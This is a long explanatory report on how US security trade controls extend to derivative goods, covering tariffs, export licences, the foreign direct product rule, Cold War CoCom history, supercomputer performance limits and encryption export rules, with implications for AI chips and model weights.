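# How national security trade controls spread to derivative goods, and what that implies for controls on AI chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights

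## What a derivative control is and how the main kinds work

A derivative control is a trade restriction that a government extends from one good to other things connected with it. For instance, a government may extend a tariff on imported steel to cover steel shelving, or a limit on selling computer chips to a foreign company to cover renting them to it. In the narrow sense, a derivative good is a product that is controlled because it contains, or was made from or with, a good or technology already under control. Governments have since applied the same reasoning to companies that share an owner and to services.

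### Import tariffs and export licences

American law has two families of security trade control, one of which restricts imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the procedure. The head of any federal department, or any "interested party", may ask the Secretary of Commerce to investigate imports of a product, and the Secretary may also start an investigation without a request. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates, and the Secretary has 270 days to report. If the report finds a threat, the president has up to 90 days to decide whether to agree and whether to act, then 15 days to implement any measure. The statute does not define "national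 security", and it tells officials to weigh unemployment and lost investment in the affected industry alongside defence needs, so they have wide discretion.

The importer pays the resulting duty. Each shipment enters under a tariff code, the number in the US Harmonized Tariff Schedule that identifies a product and determines its duty. An importer who declares the wrong code or understates the metal in a product owes the unpaid duty and may owe a penalty. Section 592 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows a penalty of up to twice the unpaid duty for negligence and up to the full domestic value of the goods for fraud.

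The other family of controls restricts exports. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules too, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and can act much faster than in a Section 232 case. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the act as authority for changing the rules without prior notice or public comment.

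Every item on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply to it. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, for example, and 3B001 covers much of the equipment for making chips. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them are exported without a licence. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the use. An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some applications with a presumption of denial and others case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China.

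Some controls apply to particular buyers, whatever they order. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In 2019, BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and more than 100 of its affiliates. Sellers then needed a licence to send those companies any item covered by the regulations, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained to clients in May 2020.

These duties still apply after an item leaves the United States, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers US-origin goods anywhere in the world. A dealer in Rotterdam who resells an American instrument to a buyer in a third country therefore has to check the same rules as the American who first shipped it. The 2018 act, as Congress passed it, provides for up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation. The maximum civil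 penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

### Six ways to extend a control

The simplest way to extend a control to derivative goods is to list more products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026), President Trump added 13 product codes for goods made of steel and aluminium in 2020, two years after the tariffs on the metals themselves. The Commerce Department added more than 400 codes in August 2025, and steel racks were added in June 2026. A list is easy to follow because importers only have to look up a product's code, but it is also easy to get around by shipping a similar product under a code not yet listed.

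A control can instead depend on how much of a particular input a product contains. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made good falls under the EAR once its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. A camera drone assembled abroad would ordinarily be covered if controlled US sensors made up 30 percent of its price, but not if they made up 5 percent. The metal tariffs use a weight test. Many of the listed products are exempt if metal makes up less than 15 percent of their weight, but since April 2026 the duty on the rest has applied to the product's full value. A $100 appliance that is 14 percent metal may therefore face no Section 232 duty, while one that is 16 percent metal is taxed on the whole $100.

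The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods whose makers used specified US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods themselves contain nothing American. The law firm Akin Gump dates the original rule to May 1959 in *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions*. In the usual modern example, a factory outside the United States that makes a phone chip for Huawei on American machines has probably needed a US licence to deliver it since May 2020.

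An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, a replacement circuit board made abroad with listed US technology may fall outside the EAR if it is sold as a spare part for an office computer. The same board falls under the EAR if the seller knows that someone will use it to repair a supercomputer in China. The seller's knowledge matters a great deal because the board looks identical in both cases.

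Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on who owns the buyer. A supplier may sell AI chips to a German carmaker without a licence, but it needs one if the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports May 2026 guidance confirming that this requirement applies in any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A much broader ownership rule, covering companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, is on hold until 10 January 2027.

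The newest extension covers a service, the rental of chips. A Chinese developer that trains a chatbot on several thousand rented chips in Norway never receives them, so a rule about shipments to Chinese companies does not obviously apply. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes part of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a licence requirement for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides computing above a set threshold to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Legally this is still a control on chips, and BIS needed an end-use test and an ownership test to extend it to rentals.

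### One machine under two tests

The content test and the direct product test can give opposite results for the same product. Suppose a company builds an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon wafers, and sells it for $1 million to a chip factory in China. The company operates in a country with no exemption from the American rules. The machine contains $250,000 worth of American pumps and valves, and a control chip, worth a few dollars, from a Taiwanese plant that runs on American equipment.

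The content test comes down to one fraction:

$$\text{US share} = \frac{\text{value of controlled US content}}{\text{value of the foreign-made product}} \times 100$$

Only parts that would need a US licence to go to China on their own count towards the numerator. If $180,000 worth of the pumps and valves would need one, the share is 18 percent. The threshold for most destinations, including China, is 25 percent, so the machine stays outside the EAR on this test. For a few countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran, the threshold is 10 percent, and an 18 percent share would bring the machine under the EAR. The numerator can also change with the destination, since a part that moves freely to one country may need a licence for another. American technology used to design the machine doesn't count, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat design and production technology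 as part of the finished product.

The direct product test sets no minimum fraction of US content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate product of using a technology or piece of software. One of these rules covers listed types of chipmaking machine bound for Macau or a D:5 country. It applies if the machine contains even one chip from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of specified US technology. The Taiwanese control chip, a part worth a few dollars, meets that condition, so the machine is now under the EAR and needs a licence for China.

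The company could redesign the machine to use a control chip from a plant with no American tools, and replace some Japanese components with American ones, which would raise the controlled content to $280,000. If no other American technology went into the machine, it would then pass the direct product test, but it would fail the content test because its US share would be 28 percent. If the company instead chose a US-origin control chip, the exact share might not matter, because the threshold is zero for machines of this kind going to D:5 countries if they contain a US-origin integrated circuit on the control list.

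A manufacturer has to pass both tests to stay outside American jurisdiction, and the surest way is to use as little from the United States as possible. Any proposal to extend these rules has to account for that incentive.

### Why controls spread, and the price

A restriction on one good changes what people buy and where they make it. If steel is subject to a tariff, a foreign manufacturer can make the same steel into racks and ship those instead. An American rack maker then pays more for its steel while competing with imported racks whose steel escaped the duty, so it has good reason to ask for protection of its own. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a formal process for such requests, and the 400-odd codes of that August came out of its first round. The administration ended the process in April 2026, though the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative can still jointly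 add products. I expect any list drawn up from requests to reflect which industries asked as much as what the armed forces need.

On the export side, production moves abroad, where a plant with American tools can make the chip that an American plant may not sell. A data centre abroad can also rent out chips to customers to whom nobody may ship them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

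Each extension of a control gives officials and exporters more to check. Customs officers who once checked steel now also check hundreds of kinds of finished goods, and may have to establish how much of an appliance's weight is metal. Chip exporters have to find out who owns their customers and who rents from them. Controls can also extend to more countries. Morrison Foerster report that the same November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS saw a risk of diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported good to an unauthorised buyer or use.

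Private companies do much of this work, calculating their own content shares and keeping the records. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can pass down the supply chain to warn customers that a product may fall under a direct product rule, but it does not accept the certificate as a substitute for the customer's own checks. If a control relies on what thousands of sellers know about their buyers, its effectiveness depends on how willing those sellers are to investigate.

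### From equipment to chips to model weights

The AI controls cover successive stages of production. Chipmaking equipment deposits, prints and etches circuits on silicon wafers, and no factory can make advanced chips without it. AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers run thousands of them together to train an AI model, and training produces the numbers called the model's weights. The weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run the model.

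In January 2025 BIS tried to extend its controls along the whole chain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, and a direct product rule for certain weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology or equipment. The control took its legal form directly from the factory rules, treating the data centre as the plant and the chips as its essential equipment. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

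Weights also differ from everything earlier in the chain because a finished set is a file, whereas an etching machine weighs tonnes and a chip has to cross a border in luggage or cargo. Training the weights takes a great many chips, but the file can be copied without them.

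## Cold War export controls and the allies, 1949–1994

An export control achieves little if the buyer can order the same machine from another country. To prevent that, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. It kept common lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet bloc and China. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty, no power of enforcement and probably no written founding agreement. CoCom started work in January 1950 with seven members, and by 1953 its members included Japan and most of NATO. It worked in secret, and each member government carried out CoCom's decisions under its own national law.

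### How the members agreed on the lists

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. Most disputes were over the industrial list because it covered civilian goods with military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. CoCom embargoed some goods on this list and allowed sales of others up to a set quantity. Members could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

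Member governments proposed changes to the control lists at periodic reviews, and every decision had to be unanimous. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that a decision was unanimous if no member dissented. The unanimity requirement applied to the lists, individual sales and the choice of target countries. Because decisions were not binding, a majority could not compel a government that disagreed, and a government that had accepted a restriction was more likely to enforce it. But unanimity also let any member block a new control. If Washington wanted to restrict a product that Bonn wanted to sell, Washington could restrict only its own exporters. It often did so, and its national list was the longest and strictest of any member's.

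A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government for an exception, and the government took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. One objection could stop the sale, but members approved most requests. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American companies nevertheless made about half of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers, which accounted for 63 percent of the value approved that year. The total value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

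CoCom's procedures gave members 18 days to decide each case, with extensions, and the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member. Some foreign companies suspected that it was delaying their cases to help their American competitors. Others blamed the number of agencies in Washington that had to review each case. A government could defy a refusal by claiming a national interest, but this happened only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, governments avoided bringing awkward cases to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

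The embargo list grew quickly during the Korean War and then shrank. One estimate puts it at 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 and 118 in July 1958. It had 161 items in 1965 and 149 in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to how much trade the list stopped, because later reviews mostly updated the technical descriptions of items already on it. Limits on computer speed, for example, were updated this way for decades.

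A paper in the CIA's released files gives three reasons why the controls had loosened by 1979. The Soviet Union had learned to make more of the controlled goods itself, many CoCom members wanted the trade that détente offered, and countries outside CoCom had started to supply the same goods. The United States had also lost much of its leverage. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but Washington never did so.

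The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan temporarily reversed the trend. In their 1987 study of export controls, the National Academies report that the United States then persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, and that senior politicians gave CoCom more attention in the 1980s than ever before.

### American claims over foreign goods

The United States already required foreign companies to get its permission before reselling licensed American goods, but at first it relied on requests to control goods made abroad. The Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955), written for visiting foreign officials, explains that the United States might ask a friendly country not to ship a product to the Soviet bloc even if CoCom had not embargoed it. It generally asked only countries that bought much of their supply of the product from the United States. Without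 a promise not to ship the product, such a country could use American supplies at home and sell its own output to the bloc.

The foreign direct product rule of 1959 turned part of this into a legal requirement. A company that sends the drawings for a machine tool abroad exports them once, but the recipient can build any number of tools from them. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) explains that the rule treated sensitive foreign goods made with sensitive American technology as if an American factory had made them. It applied only if the finished product was controlled for national security reasons and the technology was of a kind that required the recipient's written assurance against re-export to certain countries. The later Huawei rule reused wording that covers the output of a plant's "major component". That wording dates from 1964, according to Akin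 Gump.

The United States made a similar claim over foreign goods containing American parts. In 1987 the National Academies listed three grounds for American control abroad: the item came from the United States, it contained or used American products or technology, or the exporter was American or American-owned.

The Academies' 1991 study found that the United States was the only CoCom member that required its own permission for re-exports from a fellow member or a cooperating country. The other members trusted the re-exporting country's controls. The study concluded that the US requirement put American companies at a serious disadvantage.

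### The Siberian pipeline, 1981–1982

The worst dispute over these claims concerned a pipeline that was to carry Siberian natural gas to Western Europe. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas technology to the Soviet Union. European and Japanese companies took the orders that American companies had to give up, and the American companies complained to Congress (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983, *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations*).

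At the allied summit at Versailles in early June 1982, the Americans thought they had secured a promise to stop lending to the Soviet Union at below-market rates, but European leaders' statements afterwards convinced them that the Europeans would ignore it. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent foreign companies that used technology licensed from American companies. The ban applied no matter when the technology had left the United States, even if a contract had already been signed.

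John Brown Engineering was a Scottish turbine maker whose only connection with the United States was a technology agreement with General Electric. The new rules required it to get American permission to ship turbines from Scotland to the Soviet Union.

European governments called the rules illegal and told their companies to deliver. In August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign trade restrictions to forbid John Brown and three other companies to comply, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to hand over its compressors. As shipments went ahead, the Commerce Department suspended the export privileges of the companies involved, which cut them off from American goods and technology. It acted against Creusot-Loire of France on 26 August and John Brown on 9 September. By early October it had also issued orders against Italy's state-owned Nuovo Pignone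 and the German companies AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann.

On 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to fulfil a contract despite the American ban. Sensor had agreed to supply a French buyer with seismic equipment for the Soviet Union, and it argued that the ban made delivery impossible for reasons beyond its control. The court reasoned that international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, but Sensor was a Dutch company. A state may also act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or has direct effects on its territory, and the court found that this sale did neither.

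Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He presented the decision as part of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied joining any such agreement.

The June 1982 pipeline regulations applied expressly to foreign "direct products" of American technical data. The dispute over them is a large exception to the claim in *Out of Control*, a recent law review comment, that the direct product rule caused no significant controversy before 2019. The National Academies concluded in 1991 that the affair had damaged long-standing business relationships and helped give American companies a reputation as unreliable suppliers. By then Congress had limited the president's power to block exports under existing contracts, but only for controls imposed for foreign policy reasons, as the pipeline ban was. A president who cites national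 security has more freedom to block those exports.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The pipeline sanctions failed because the allies had never agreed to them. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, the allies had agreed to the control, but two companies evaded it.

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company narrowly majority-owned by Toshiba Corporation, arranged to supply a Leningrad factory with four machines for cutting ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* puts the price at $17.4 million. Each machine could shape a propeller 30 feet across while moving along nine axes at once. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987), CoCom allowed its members to export only two-axis tools. The computer controls came from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state.

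Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model, which CoCom permitted, and that they would go to a civilian electricity project. At least two were in place by the end of 1983. A law firm that later investigated the sales for Toshiba Corporation found secretive meetings, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*. The American government did not learn of the deal until 1986. Even then, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, a senior Defense Department official at first insisted that he knew Kongsberg and the company was clean.

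The Pentagon said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. Navies find submarines by their noise, and a smoother, more precisely shaped propeller makes less of it. The U.S. Naval Institute wrote in 1987 that better propellers had reportedly contributed a great deal to the quieting of Soviet boats. The timing weakens the Pentagon's claim, because the Victor III, a markedly quieter Soviet submarine, entered service in the late 1970s, several years before the machines arrived. The machines may well have helped with later classes, but nobody has published a measurement that separates the effect of the propellers from that of quieter engines and better mountings.

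In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol and demanded sanctions, which the Reagan administration resisted. A government paper in the CIA's files argues that mandatory trade sanctions would invite retaliation and make other countries less willing to cooperate on export controls. The CIA gave the same briefing to everyone who asked for one, so the administration could not win the argument by knowing more than its opponents.

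In the trade act of 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and, with exceptions, barred both parent companies from federal contracts for the same period. Toshiba Corporation could still sell computers and televisions to American consumers. In Japan, a court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in March 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the machines were sold. The time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

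The scandal also led CoCom to look at how well its members enforced the lists. A working group set up in January 1988 wrote a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and members promised in 1990 to meet it by April 1991.

### What the controls achieved

The best argument for CoCom is that NATO relied on better technology instead of trying to match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons. Each year by which the Soviet Union lagged behind therefore had military value. The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, whose book Bunk's *Cold Controls* reviews, describe the aim during the height of the Cold War as a lead in time. By that standard, a control can succeed even if the goods eventually get through. The Soviet Union obtained its propeller machines, but only with false paperwork and the help of two companies willing to break the law. Even French officials, who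 complained about CoCom more than most, told the Office of Technology Assessment that it was useful for slowing the transfer of technology.

Critics of the controls could point to leaks and to alternative suppliers. A French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland probably helped Soviet chipmaking. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom and could supply some of the goods on its lists, and newly industrialising countries could soon supply more. Controls that the United States imposed alone did even less to stop a determined buyer. In 1978 President Carter blocked the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French company eventually won the contract.

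Nobody can observe what the Soviet armed forces would have bought under open trade, so the length of any delay the controls caused is a matter of judgement. The evidence of delay is still much stronger for controls that the main suppliers shared than for those that the United States tried to impose on them. The United States sought Dutch and Japanese agreement again decades later, when it wanted to restrict chipmaking equipment.

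In 1991 the National Academies recommended reforming CoCom rather than abolishing it. They proposed a much shorter industrial list and a presumption that members would approve a sale if the buyer accepted verifiable conditions on how the goods would be used. Members had already agreed in June 1990 to replace the industrial list with a smaller "core list", after the United States proposed an overhaul on 1 May.

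CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar's members also agree on common lists, but none of them can veto another's sale. The United States kept its own rules on re-exports, American parts and the direct products of American technology.

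## Controls on computers, encryption code and satellites, 1990–2014

When CoCom agreed in June 1990 to shorten its industrial list, it also adopted a new way of measuring computers. Until then the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, had jointly controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name. The new measure, composite theoretical performance, gave every computer a rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter could calculate from the design without running the machine. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that the two governments agreed in 1991 to treat any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer.

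A numerical limit automatically covers new supercomputers, but it also covers ordinary computers once they become fast enough. By February 1993 Silicon Graphics was building powerful desktop workstations for engineers that exceeded the limit. When President Clinton visited the company, an employee challenged him about this. The United States wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

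### Raising the limit

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, while the rules practically forbade sales to Tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later increases. The table gives the general supercomputer limit for 1991 and 1994 and the Tier 3 civilian limit for later years.

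| Date announced or issued | Limit (MTOPS) | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Engineers' workstations, by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Mid-range servers at 4,000–5,000, by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Mid-range servers, on course for 7,500 by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of cheap machines at about 70,000, already built by May 1999 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Four-processor computers at 24,000, due that autumn |
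| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters at about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 32-processor servers at about 190,000, by early 2002 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Chinese clusters of ordinary machines, by 2006 |

Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Officials increasingly based the limit on what manufacturers were about to sell in bulk. They chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. They reportedly chose 190,000 because it matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

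Two diversions gave Congress reason to distrust the higher limits. After Washington refused to sell Russia computers for nuclear work, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM machines. It installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha. The Sun machine went back to the United States, and Russia eventually moved the IBMs to a commercial centre in the same town.

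In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to give notice of any sale of a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to check the machines after delivery. To raise the threshold, the president had to justify the increase to Congress and then wait six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

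The new procedures created a lot of paperwork but few licence applications. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Only 141 of them needed a licence. China accounted for 1,924 of the 4,092. By January 2002 officials were about 700 inspections behind, and the backlog included computers that were by then too slow for the controls to cover.

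GAO doubted that foreign competition justified the higher limits. *Export Controls*, GAO testimony based on a September 1998 report, said American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3 countries. GAO's analysis also suggested that those countries had no unrestricted foreign source of computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the existing controls were ineffective. A buyer could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster, in which each machine works on part of a problem, and reach about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said people in China and India knew how to do this. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without the manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

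GAO also complained that the White House's August 2000 justification for the new limit mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The argument about clusters did not address this. The administration had mostly asked which computers it could still control, and had done much less to find out what Russia or China would gain from the ones it released.

### What makes a computer controllable

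Goodman and colleagues had set out both questions in 1995. They argued that computer controls make sense only if an important security problem requires a fast computer, a hostile country has the skills to use one for that problem, and the computer has features that let a government control it. They called the last condition controllability and treated it as a matter of degree.

A large supercomputer of the period was easy to control. It cost tens of millions of dollars and often needed liquid cooling and its own power supply. The manufacturer sold it directly and sent engineers to install and service it. Only a few dozen such machines were in use, so the manufacturer knew where each one was.

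A mid-range server such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, by contrast, could run without a specially built room and for years without a service visit. Thousands were in use, many sold through dealers, so no single company followed each one from the factory to the customer. A basic version cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, which many university and corporate departments could afford. The buyer could start with a model below the limit and add processor boards later without the manufacturer knowing.

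The second-hand trade made tracking even harder. One manufacturer of high-end machines told the researchers that half its systems left their original site within four years. Companies' estimates of how many installations they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues judged that a server of this kind became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale.

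On that basis they put the lowest workable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The highest sensible limit depended on military needs, because a limit above those needs would release the machines it was supposed to withhold. One group of research and design uses started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at 10,000. The range between the lowest and highest limits was therefore narrow, and by their forecast it would close within a few years unless new military uses appeared.

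Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding any military use that clearly met all three conditions. They also asked the security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, but got few answers. The government was therefore raising the limits without knowing much about the threat. This supports GAO's criticism, even if the old limits were unenforceable.

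Processors were harder to control than finished computers. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) noted that manufacturers made popular models in runs of 100,000 or more, and that hundreds of processors could fit in a suitcase. But it also warned against equating a pile of processors with a supercomputer. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel machines, and the hardware was nearly useless without it.

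India installed an American Cray in 1986 for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by those conditions and the price, Indian institutes built their own computers from commercial processors. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 of these Param computers, some of them in Canada, France and Germany.

### A new formula

By 2006 the rating itself had become a problem. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in great quantity for graphics and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long:

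$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the peak rate of each processor in trillions of operations per second. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor, a specialised type found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The first limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. BIS wanted to keep controlling specialised machines while lifting controls on the commodity clusters that China was already building.

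The new limit also rose, doubling to 1.5 WT in June 2011, doubling again in 2012 and reaching 8.0 WT in August 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributes the last increase to processors with four, eight or more cores. The weights had delayed further increases by separating specialised machines from ordinary ones, but ordinary processors kept improving. Total processing performance, the measure for today's AI chips, again counts operations on numbers with few bits.

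The computer limit also determined when American parts brought a foreign computer under US control. The de minimis rule usually allowed foreign goods to contain some US content, but the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) describes an exception. A foreign computer above the limit and bound for a Tier 3 country lost this allowance if it contained controlled American semiconductors other than memory chips. Raising the limit therefore released some foreign computers along with the American ones.

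### Encryption code and the printed book

Encryption software was harder to control because a buyer could copy it at almost no cost. In the early 1990s the State Department classed most of it as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons exports, but allowed easy export of mass-market programs with short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys.

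Keys of 40 bits were too short to keep messages secure. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used spare computer time to break a message protected by the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. From the start of 1997 companies could export 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys, if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

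Foreign companies meanwhile sold products with longer keys. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. American companies took such counts as proof that the controls did nothing but reduce their sales. The government reasonably replied that it aimed to keep strong encryption from becoming a standard feature of the software everybody used. Counts of products on sale did not measure how many people used them. But the growth of online commerce weakened the government's argument, because banks and shops needed strong encryption in ordinary browsers.

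The export rules also exempted source code, the instructions programmers write, if it was printed on paper but not if it was on a disk. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version in a set of books with more than 6,000 pages, which could be exported legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program.

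As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein asked the government whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The government replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it in any form, according to Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a summary for law students. He sued, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence before publication violated the First Amendment. A federal district court in California agreed. After President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996, the court found the Commerce rules unconstitutional as well.

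A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision in May 1999. Judge Bright joined the majority but wrote that code also has "a functional purpose of controlling computers", which the First Amendment does not protect (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The court agreed in September and withdrew the May opinion in the same order (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*), so the most famous ruling that code is speech does not bind any court.

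The administration changed the rules again before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post open source encryption code online if they notified the government. The appeals court sent Bernstein's case back in April 2000. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that he amended his complaint because he still found the rules too burdensome. His renewed challenge failed in 2003.

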